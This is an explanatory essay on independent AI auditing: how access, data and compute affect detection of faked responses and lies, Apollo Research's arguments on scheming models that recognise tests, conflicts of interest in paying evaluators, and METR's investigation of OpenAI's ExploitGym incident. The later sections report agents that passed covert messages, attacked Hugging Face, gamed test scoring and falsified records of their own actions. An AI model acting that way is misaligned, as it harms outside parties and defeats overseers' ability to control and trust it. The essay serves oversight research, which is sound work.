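*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how far an auditor can make up for limited access with other resources. It varies how much of the model the auditor can see, how much data they can collect from it, and how much computing power they have for analysis.

For each audit, the researchers trained neural networks, which they call probes, to act as auditors. They measured computing power by the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the probe. They trained probes 64 times with each combination of the three resources, under different random conditions, then mapped which combinations produced equally good audits.

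Access increased in steps. A probe with the least access received only the model's answer. The next step added the score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further steps added the model's hidden layers (the layers of processing between its input and output) one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

| | Fairness gap | Faked responses | Lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Detect when a developer returns the model's response to a different input | Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie |
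| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

The classifiers are simple models that sort inputs into two classes, such as "approve" and "reject". The language models are much larger, with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

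AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector separates two kinds of case. Here, it is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always scores the lie higher has an AUROC of 1.

For the fairness gap, queries and computing power mattered most. Larger probes reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access usually reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to measure it.

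The need for computing power probably comes largely from the method. The probes had to learn from examples how to turn a batch of answers into an estimate, whereas the auditor in the loan example only has to subtract one approval rate from another. The result about queries should apply more widely, although the experiment covered only small batches of at most 50 queries per group, which would give a standard error of 10 percentage points in the loan example.

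### When the answers may be fake

In the second audit, the simulated developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's response to a different input from the one it was asked about. The researchers made this hard to spot by choosing a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

Probes given only the final answers had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries or parameters they had. An "approve" looks the same whichever application produced it. Averaged over the other resources, access to the score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it retained information about the input that later layers had lost. Extra queries stopped helping much after about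 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

This result bears most directly on accountability. A research partner may assume that the developer's answers are real, since the two are working on the same question. An adversarial auditor must test that assumption, because a developer that fears an embarrassing finding has a motive to supply better answers. In this experiment, internal access mattered most for testing whether the answers were real. The auditors with the most reason to doubt the answers tend to be the least able to check them, because outside researchers and civil society groups typically have only black-box access.

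Outputs might still expose a cheat despite the 0.50 result, because each probe judged one response at a time, without comparing it with the same model's other responses. A human auditor could ask overlapping questions and look for contradictions. That might catch a careless developer, but not one that answered every test question with a second, better-behaved model. To detect that substitution, the auditor could compare the responses with those that ordinary accounts receive, which requires no access to internals.

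Internal access also gave far from perfect protection. Even with the gains, the average AUROC was only about 0.7, although that average includes probes with very little data. The simulated developer was also fairly honest about internals, because it handed over the real activations for the substituted input. A more dishonest developer might fabricate activations too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder, since the developer would have to fake many layers. They add that an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and a way to check consistency across many samples to detect it. An auditor who receives activations through the developer's own interface therefore still relies partly on the developer. Running the model on a machine that the auditor controls would be safer.

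Deep access can also make it harder for auditors to keep their tests secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have privacy needs, such as keeping their test questions from the developer. Auditors who run their tests on a developer's computers to read a model's activations may reveal those questions, and the developer can then prepare for the test.

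### Detecting lies

The third audit used real language models and transcripts from Liars' Bench, a dataset that labels replies as honest or as lies. In the main setting, a user asks a model whether a statement is true. The model is told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe cannot see these instructions. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly.

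Most of the benefit of access came from a single hidden layer, the one nearest the output. Access to it raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts could not fully replace this access. Probes given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers reached an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of probes given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Probes given 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035.

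This suggests a possible compromise for a developer reluctant to expose a whole model, but the averages hide large differences between models. Using only the text of the replies, probes reached 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A rule based on one model could easily require too much or too little access to another.

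The probes had a more serious problem with kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on familiar lies but only 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, models denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful intention. In another, they claimed the opposite of how they had previously described themselves. The probes did worst when a model chose a different answer from the one it would give under neutral conditions. In that setting, with 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

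More data often made this problem slightly worse, and more access also made it worse for some kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learnt details specific to the lies in their training data, possibly including traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor with excellent access and a high-scoring detector could therefore still miss important lies.

The study has other limits. The fairness and faking results come from small classifiers with five input features, which are very different from a commercial chatbot. The lie experiment used large models, but only one audit task and ready-made transcripts. The auditors were simulated and could not choose their next question based on the last answer, as a person would. The researchers treat their scores as a lower bound, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. But their charts of equivalent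 combinations use the best of the 64 runs, which overstates the probes' performance. I would be wary of writing any of these equivalences into a contract.

The broad difference between the tasks is more credible because it follows from where the relevant information is. The information needed to find a fairness gap is in the model's outputs, while some of the information needed to detect a faked response is inside the model.

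### Claims that something never happens

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Apollo Research, which worked on the paper, wrote in an accompanying note, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), that evaluators should establish why a model behaves as it does as well as what it does. In Apollo's view, looking inside the model gives greater confidence in claims about safety. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

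Outputs are weak support for a claim that a model never does something. If an auditor runs n tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, that limit is 0.3%, so a product that answers ten million requests a day could still fail up to 30,000 times a day. The limit holds only if the tests resemble the requests the product gets. If one odd phrase triggers a backdoor, an auditor could run a million ordinary tests without finding it.

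Disproving a safety claim is much easier than confirming it, because one bad answer is enough. A critic with an ordinary account can therefore refute a claim they could never confirm with that access. Casper's argument applies most strongly to auditors who want to certify that a model is safe, and much less to journalists looking for a counterexample.

Two other experiments that Goyal and colleagues cite support the argument to different degrees. In one, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. In the other, deception detectors that used model internals did only slightly better than those that did not.

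Charnock and colleagues offer a more detailed way to describe what an evaluator gets. They distinguish access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed, and combine the three into levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Outputs, including those of checkpoints and of a version that does not refuse requests; chain of thought; filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), topics in the training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
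| AL2 | Also word probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Also how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also activations and full access to the filters | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They think developers can clearly achieve AL2. They reported that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

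Under one proposal, minor updates would get AL1, significant jumps in capability AL2, and still larger jumps AL3, which would also apply when the decision to release a model depends on the result. Greater risk is a good reason for more thorough checking, but the access a claim requires depends on what evidence would test it. A claim about a minor update may be testable only with access to the model's internals, while anyone may be able to check a claim about a powerful new model by counting its answers. An access agreement should consider both the risk and the evidence needed.

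Charnock and colleagues agree that deeper access can partly compensate for a short evaluation, since word probabilities reduce the number of samples needed. But they think some weaknesses, such as backdoors, would remain very hard to find from outputs even if the evaluator had the full training dataset. This is compatible with Goyal and colleagues' results on how many queries can replace deeper access, because more queries can replace access only if the outputs contain the information the auditor needs.

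### Claims about how a model was made and used

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the public can use it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

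Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so it is hard to dispute Apollo's point that testing the final checkpoint would have come too late to prevent the harm.

Models can also recognise tests. Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently afterwards. The auditor would be deceived much as if the developer had faked the responses, but the developer might be equally deceived.

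Earlier checkpoints could help evaluators detect scheming if the model was worse at hiding its intentions then. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it is careful about when it misbehaves and evaluators cannot understand its thinking well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. One of these conditions may not hold for an earlier version, and further training may then remove the visible signs of scheming without removing the goal. Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but describes itself as very uncertain. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in the wild, so nobody knows how to test for one properly even with perfect access.

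Apollo proposes three kinds of examination. Tests of intermediate checkpoints show how the model's behaviour changed. Inspections of the training data can show whether training rewarded the bad behaviour, and whether the cause was one faulty dataset or a pressure spread across hundreds of training tasks. Reviews of the company's decisions show how it responded to warning signs. Suppose a developer notices alarming reasoning and trains the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be reasonable, but doing it repeatedly could teach the model to hide what it is thinking. An auditor might miss this pattern in any one checkpoint or dataset, but could see it in a record of the decisions.

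A broad claim may therefore need several kinds of access. Apollo Research breaks the claim that a model does not try to subvert its developer into four parts: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it during internal use, and the developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred. Checking the first part requires training records, and the third requires logs of internal use. The other two require extensive testing of the model and of the monitoring around it. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo announced a pilot at OpenAI that covers the same four areas.

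Apollo has an interest in this argument because it intends to carry out such assessments. But UK AISI also describes testing at intervals across a model's life as a more sophisticated approach. It suggests testing when a model overtakes the previous best during training, after major changes to a released system, and when outside advances make a model more capable. These reasons for repeated testing hold even if scheming never becomes a problem. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that many existing evaluation methods are poorly suited to systems that act on their own over time. For such systems, the auditor probably needs a log of the actions as well as the final result.

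### What access has to produce

By September 2026, major AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. Access is easy to mistake for evidence when a developer advertises how much it has let outsiders see. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* offers three questions that help distinguish them: what is the claim, what did the test measure, and what evidence connects the two?

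Even full access to a model may not be enough to check a claim about it. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot does not lie to users, and auditors with full access to its hidden layers run a lie detector on 100,000 replies, of which 100 are lies. If they set the detector to flag 1% of honest replies, it will produce 999 false alarms. Assuming the scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 will catch about 83 of the lies, while one with an AUROC of 0.67 will catch about four.

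The auditors would have the same access in both cases. To know which result to expect, they would need evidence that their detector works on the kinds of lies this chatbot tells, and an AUROC of 0.99 on instructed lies does not provide it.

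## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Even with good access and well-tested methods, evaluators have to judge how long to keep looking, whether an odd result is a flaw or noise, and how strongly to word the summary. If the company under examination chose and pays them, these judgements can affect their income. This conflict of interest can distort a report even without bribery or lying.

### How a company gets a lenient report

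A company that chooses its own auditor can get a lenient report even if the auditor is honest, because auditors differ in how strict they are. Suppose ten firms are able to examine a model, and five would call a certain result a serious flaw while the other five would think it too minor to mention. If someone picks the auditor at random, the flaw has a 50% chance of appearing in the report. A company that knows the firms' past work can pick one of the lenient five and cut that chance to zero. If it has to give access to two firms picked at random, the chance that both are lenient is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%, so there is a 78% chance that at least one will report the flaw.

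Payment affects the auditor after the company has chosen it. As with researchers who depend on a developer's systems, the expected cost of a harsh report is the added risk of losing the client multiplied by what the client is worth. For a commercial firm, that worth includes everything else it sells to the same client. Suppose a firm earns a profit of $1 million a year from auditing a developer and $10 million from other work for it, and believes a harsh report would raise the risk of losing both by 10 percentage points. The report would then cost the firm $1.1 million a year in expected profit, compared with $100,000 if it did only the audit. This is why many rules on auditors' independence cover more than the audit fee.

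Auditors have a reason to be strict, because a firm that approves a product shortly before a disaster may damage its reputation and lose other clients. This incentive is strongest when failures come to light soon and people can trace them to something the auditor should have noticed. If a model causes harm two years and several updates after the audit, the auditor can plausibly say that it examined a different system.

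### Evidence from other industries

Other industries have dealt with this problem for decades. Raji and colleagues compared those industries' audit systems, mainly in the United States, and brought together research on what makes audits reliable.

| Field | Who examines | What researchers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company accounts | Accounting firms; in the US, a public board inspects the firms | Firms open to the board's inspections did better audits than firms it could not inspect. Audits were worse when the client was willing to buy other services from the auditor later. |
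| Car emissions | Private testing stations | Owners who could choose an inspector favoured lenient ones. Stations with more services to sell passed more cars that should have failed. |
| Supply chains | Outside monitors | In nearly 17,000 audits, monitors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. |
| Credit ratings | Rating agencies | Teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with the client. |
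| Nursing homes | Public agencies | Complaints predicted how homes performed at later inspections. Unannounced visits gave better information about the quality of care. |

Whether a company pays for its third-party audit typically depends on whether the auditor is public or private. Public agencies inspect nursing homes, for example, while private parties test children's toys. Public inspectors have too few staff to go everywhere, so they are more likely to wait for a complaint or a warning sign. Every scheme in the comparison that lets a company choose and pay its own auditor requires some form of accreditation. Only a minority require auditors to rotate.

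In the best-known failure, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Raji and colleagues write that these payments, and Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client, are widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect accounting firms. Similar pressure appears to affect advisers on executive pay, who recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also sold those executives other services.

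One study, however, found that the prospect of selling other services did not affect the quality of the expert reports that takeover targets receive, though it may have lowered the fees. Selling a client other services therefore does not always corrupt a report, but on balance the evidence is against allowing it.

Most of these studies use observational data from real markets, which makes causes hard to separate. For example, a company that hires a lenient auditor may also have more to hide. In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning participants to work under different rules.

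### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants there hired private auditors to measure their pollution for the state regulator. The economists kept some plants under this system and moved others, chosen at random, to a new one.

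The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Under the new one, they were much less likely to wrongly report that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution. This reduction matters most for designing an audit system, because it shows that better reporting changed how the companies behaved as well as what the regulator knew.

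Raji and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that auditors are more accurate when they are paid from a common pool. But the plants under the new rules also had randomly assigned auditors and repeat measurements, so the trial is stronger evidence for the combined changes than for the pool alone. A scheme that adopts the pool but lets companies keep choosing their auditors may not produce the same result.

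The result is harder to apply to AI for two reasons. A second technician can measure the same chimney and get a comparable number, but there is often no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. Gujarat's plants were also subject to a regulator's power. If nobody can act on a bad report about an AI model, accurate reporting may do less to change the developer's behaviour.

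### What each remedy fixes, and what it costs

Random assignment prevents a company from choosing a lenient auditor, and it also weakens the company's threat to take the work elsewhere. Its main drawback in AI is that the evaluator may be poorly suited to the task. Few organisations can test a frontier model, and a group that specialises in biological weapons may know little about how chatbots affect teenagers. Evaluators would therefore have to be drawn at random within each specialty, where there might be only two or three candidates. Developers would also need a right to object to an evaluator with ties to a competitor. A limit on the number of objections, like the limit on how many jurors a lawyer can reject, would stop a developer from rejecting evaluators until it got a friendly one.

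If a central fund pays auditors, a company can't cut off a particular auditor's income. Developers can still supply the money, for example through a levy on the computing power they use for training. But the body that runs the fund becomes, in effect, the auditors' client. It might prefer cheap audits or be too easily influenced by the developer that contributes most. A fixed fee also gives auditors no financial reason to do more than the minimum. The accuracy payments in Gujarat helped correct this weakness.

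Foundation funding gives evaluators some of the same independence without new legislation. However, grants run out, and a risk that interests no major donor may go untested. A donor who owns shares in a developer also brings back the original conflict of interest. A developer that dislikes a report cannot cancel the evaluator's grant, but it can still refuse the evaluator access to its models next time.

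Governments can fund inspectors who do not need the company's business. These inspectors depend instead on government budgets and priorities, and they may still fail to measure the right things. Raji and colleagues point out that the US government's regular test of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups until an outside audit, *Gender Shades*, drew attention to them. For years, therefore, the test did not show that the software misidentified Asian and African American people as much as 100 times as often as white men. The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices that use AI, has largely relied on the manufacturers' own benchmarks, which are drawn from limited past data.

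Spot checks deter auditors from writing lenient reports. Suppose a firm gains $100,000 by going easy on a client, a second team re-examines one audit in five, and that team catches a lenient report 80% of the time. The chance of getting caught is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, so the penalty must exceed $625,000 to make leniency unprofitable on average. Accounting firms that the PCAOB can inspect have a better record, which is consistent with this reasoning. For AI, the second team would need the same access as the first, so more people would know the developer's secrets. The developer would also have to preserve the exact checkpoint and the surrounding safeguards so that both teams examine the same system.

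Rotation is meant to keep evaluators from becoming too familiar with the companies they evaluate. Sarbanes-Oxley requires accounting firms to change the lead partner on each audit periodically, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. One study found few benefits overall, though companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change, which suggests that a new partner notices errors the previous one missed. But a departing auditor also takes away knowledge of the company that took a long time to build. Similarly, food inspectors who often visit the same sites may become more expert, but they also become easier to pressure or bribe.

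This trade-off is particularly awkward for the most ambitious kind of AI audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which run from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up against deception. Continuous verification would keep auditors working with the same company for a long time, which has made other auditors lenient. But if they were replaced often, newcomers would struggle to understand a company that changes every month. Replacing part of the team each year would be a reasonable compromise. An outsider could also review the team's conclusions.

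A cooling-off period is a minimum gap before someone can move between an auditor and a company it examines. It makes an evaluator less likely to go easy on a future employer or on former colleagues. But the people who best understand how a developer trains its models have often worked for one, and a strict ban would exclude many of them just when evaluators are trying to expand. A narrower rule would let former employees join an evaluator at once but keep them off audits of their old company for a year or two. Moves from an evaluator to a developer need a firmer rule, because the prospect of a much higher salary can influence an evaluator long before any job offer.

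Accreditation helps buyers and the public tell competent auditors from incompetent ones, and lets the accrediting body expel auditors who break the rules. It does little to reduce the incentive to please a client. Arthur Andersen's auditors, for example, were licensed accountants. Accreditation could also exclude the journalists and campaign groups whom Raji and colleagues want to bring in, if the entry requirements favour large firms.

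No single remedy solves every problem, so it matters how they are combined. Raji and colleagues favour having a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying the auditor from a central fund. An oversight board would set standards and discipline auditors. It could also decide whether to require auditor rotation and whether to bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. By contrast, the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act counted auditors as "independent" even though the company chose and paid them.

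### AI auditing before the embedded evaluators

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) published the first systematic survey of AI auditing, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, when the field was small and loosely organised. They catalogued 438 people from 189 organisations who audited AI systems or did closely related work. They surveyed contacts at all 189, received 152 responses and conducted ten interviews. In one interview, Meredith Whittaker said that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point".

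Only 56 of the respondents had personally taken part in an audit. Twelve identified as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party. The survey's definitions differed slightly from those of conventional auditing. It counted anyone under contract to the company as a second party, and reserved "third party" for people with no contract or obligation to it. Only one of the ten interviews was with a third-party auditor, a journalist. The survey therefore provides less evidence about the experience of adversarial auditors than its size suggests.

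Auditors lacked widely used standards and clear guidance from regulators. Outsiders could not tell what an audit had involved, so they could hardly verify a company's claim that its system had been audited. The three researchers warned that such claims might make bias and harm worse.

The dispute over the cooperative audit of Pymetrics illustrates the problem. The outside researchers, working under contract, had unusually good access: they examined the company's code and tested it on deliberately biased data. But Pymetrics funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. When the company marketed the result as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", many in the research community behind the conference where it appeared objected in an open letter. The technical work may have been sound, but readers could not easily tell whether the company's money and staff had influenced what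 the auditors examined or how they described it.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations. Companies that build or use AI systems would have to undergo independent audits against clear standards, and people would be told when an automated system is making decisions about them. Auditors would have to disclose the main parts of their findings for peer review. They would also consider harm that has already occurred, using a standard system for reporting incidents, and directly involve the people most likely to be harmed. The auditors themselves would be evaluated and perhaps accredited.

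These recommendations would make poor audits easier to spot. But a company could follow all six literally and still choose and pay its auditor. Much depends on what "independent" means.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that even the best outside assessments of frontier AI lacked features that are standard in more established industries. They define frontier AI auditing as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep access to confidential information. The choice of auditor is more important when the evidence is confidential, because readers who cannot see it have to rely on the auditor's judgement.

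### Conditions on money and conflicts of interest

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 is more specific about what independence requires. A developer should not own or govern the organisation that evaluates it. The evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer and should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. It should disclose any potential conflicts of interest and take steps to reduce them.

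These conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator a flat fee, but this year's findings may still affect whether the developer renews the contract next year. In a separate condition, the signatories ask for funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence they will keep their money after an unflattering report, but they don't prescribe a method. A developer could pay several years' fees in advance to an independent trustee, or agree to a contract that it can end only if the evaluator breaks the rules.

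The letter also asks developers to embed more than one evaluation organisation and to let evaluators disclose where their conclusions differ. This would partly make up for the lack of random assignment. A developer could still choose lenient firms, but it would have to find more than one, and a strict firm might embarrass the others by disclosing where it disagrees with them.

The signatories cite AEF-1, the Forum's own standard, as an example of how to write such conditions into formal terms. They link to early adoption by Transluce in a mental health evaluation, METR in a report on frontier risks, and SecureBio in its principles. Adoption by evaluators helps but is not enough, because the developer also has to accept the terms. The signatories concede that much more work is needed.

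Several of them have an interest in the condition on other business, because they run evaluation organisations that could compete for this work with the big consulting firms it would tend to exclude. The evidence from accounting and car testing still supports the condition.

### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026, the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be the consulting company Accenture, an arrangement that the condition on other business would appear to rule out. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its evaluators will test the models and their safeguards and assess alignment. They will have access comparable to an employee's, which should let them follow models through training, talk to staff and check whether Anthropic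 is keeping its safety commitments.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. These sums are projected investments rather than audit fees.

Anthropic chose the evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that it will also fund the work directly. The company thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, but says neither exists yet. This is a fair defence of starting now, since waiting for a public fund could mean years with no embedded evaluator, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose a firm with which it already did so much business.

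Accenture and Anthropic do extensive business together. In December 2025, they announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Anthropic called its largest deployment. The companies also set up a business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, and planned joint products for industries such as banking and healthcare.

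Accenture is therefore Anthropic's contractor, its customer and its partner in selling Claude. The evaluation contract alone makes Accenture a second-party auditor under the definitions used by Costanza-Chock and colleagues. The sales partnership probably creates the strongest pressure. If Accenture's evaluators reported a serious safety problem in Claude, they would be warning their own firm's clients about a product that their colleagues recommend. Accenture could lose consulting income even if Anthropic accepted the criticism and renewed the evaluation contract.

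The arrangement could still produce honest work. Accenture sells to businesses and governments in many industries, so it is less likely than a small nonprofit to need Anthropic's money to survive. A firm that invests heavily in a new evaluation business also needs other developers and the public to trust it. Because Faculty is a specialist unit, Accenture could keep Faculty's evaluators apart from the people who sell Claude. That would help most if the evaluators' pay and promotion did not depend on those sales, and if someone outside both companies could check that the two groups were separate.

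On 15 October, Anthropic published its own criteria for evaluators. Evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models, and they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may well not depend on Anthropic financially. Its operational independence is less clear because so many of its developers use Claude Code, although they could presumably switch to a competitor's tool with some difficulty.

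The AI Evaluator Forum's condition is stricter because it excludes any significant business with the developer, even business the evaluator doesn't depend on. The car-testing evidence favours the stricter version. A testing station rarely depends on any one car owner, yet stations with more to sell still passed more cars that should have failed. An evaluator may also go easy on a client it doesn't depend on, because it would rather keep the business.

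Anthropic is now also working with SecureBio, has begun to give a team from METR access like an employee's, and is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators makes any one conflict of interest matter less. If METR and Accenture examine the same question, readers can compare the two reports and see any problem that METR found and Accenture missed. This protection is much weaker if each evaluator works on a different question, because nobody repeats Accenture's work.

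That update is Anthropic's fullest statement of what it means by independence. A week later, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Anthropic still selects every evaluator on its list. It could address part of this doubt without waiting for a government fund by letting an outside body choose the next evaluator and by publishing what it pays each one and the grounds on which it can end the contract.

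## Setting the scope of an evaluation inside a company

An evaluator working inside a company rarely knows beforehand where the important evidence is. A strange entry in a log may point to an earlier training run, or an engineer may mention a second system with the same fault. Whether the evaluator can follow such a lead depends on the agreement with the developer.

An agreement can limit the questions an evaluator may ask, the material they may examine, or both. If it limits the questions, the evaluator cannot investigate other things they discover, even when the data they would need is on the same computer. The finished report then leaves out whole topics, and readers may not notice unless they have first thought about what a full inquiry would cover. If the agreement limits the material, the evaluator may be free to ask anything about one training run, for example, but cannot open the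 records of the next, so the report's conclusions apply to less than its headline suggests.

### Six days and seven questions

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into software using one specified security flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but many found a place to leave each other messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face.

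OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

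The two sides agreed on seven questions. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them for anything besides tests? What instructions did the agents have? What did they do, and in what order? How did they reason? Did they conceal their actions? Did they work together? Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour? OpenAI asked to include the last question. The other six resemble questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

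Several of METR's answers are quite firm, though it calls them preliminary. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into as instructed. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the team read showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsifications the team found were small trials.

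To check how much it was missing, the team also took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent whose transcript it had. It concluded that those agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Any evaluator who works from records selected by the developer needs a check like this, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the records are complete or were chosen to suit the developer.

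### Where the leads ran out

One OpenAI researcher told the team that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them carried out requests from other agents. The team could not investigate this because the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

The agreement also left out the questions of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether they had used the same message board to attack anyone else. The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs either. METR could therefore describe what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but not why OpenAI had ended up with agents like these or whether a similar incident was likely. Hugging Face's customers would probably most like answers to those last two questions.

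OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It told the team that a model had first gained administrator access to the affected system on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but the team could not check the start date. Agents had already been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

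The closing date weakened even the answers that were in scope. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, when agents already had enough control to alter or delete messages. The team thought it unlikely that the agents had done so, but could not check because it had no transcripts from that final week. A cut-off that seems a sensible way to keep the work manageable can exclude the evidence needed to trust earlier material.

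The team could not query the unreleased model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant the team could only read what the model had done. They could not rerun a scene with one detail changed, which is the most direct way to find out what caused a decision.

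According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier said that to investigate such an incident thoroughly, investigators should be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, the developer would also retrain models without parts of that data to see what changed. At OpenAI, the team got nearly complete transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. It did not get access to the main model, and how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope.

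The wording of the finished report shows these limits. The team often writes that it "cannot rule out" something, such as a few agents running on other models or falsifications too subtle to spot. It writes "OpenAI stated" where it had to take the company's word, for example that the research model was never meant to become a product. Readers can learn a lot about an evaluator's access by marking every such sentence and counting the main conclusions that depend on them. This only works if the evaluator is as careful as METR was here, because a less careful one might have repeated the company's statements as its own findings.

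### Time and the choice of records

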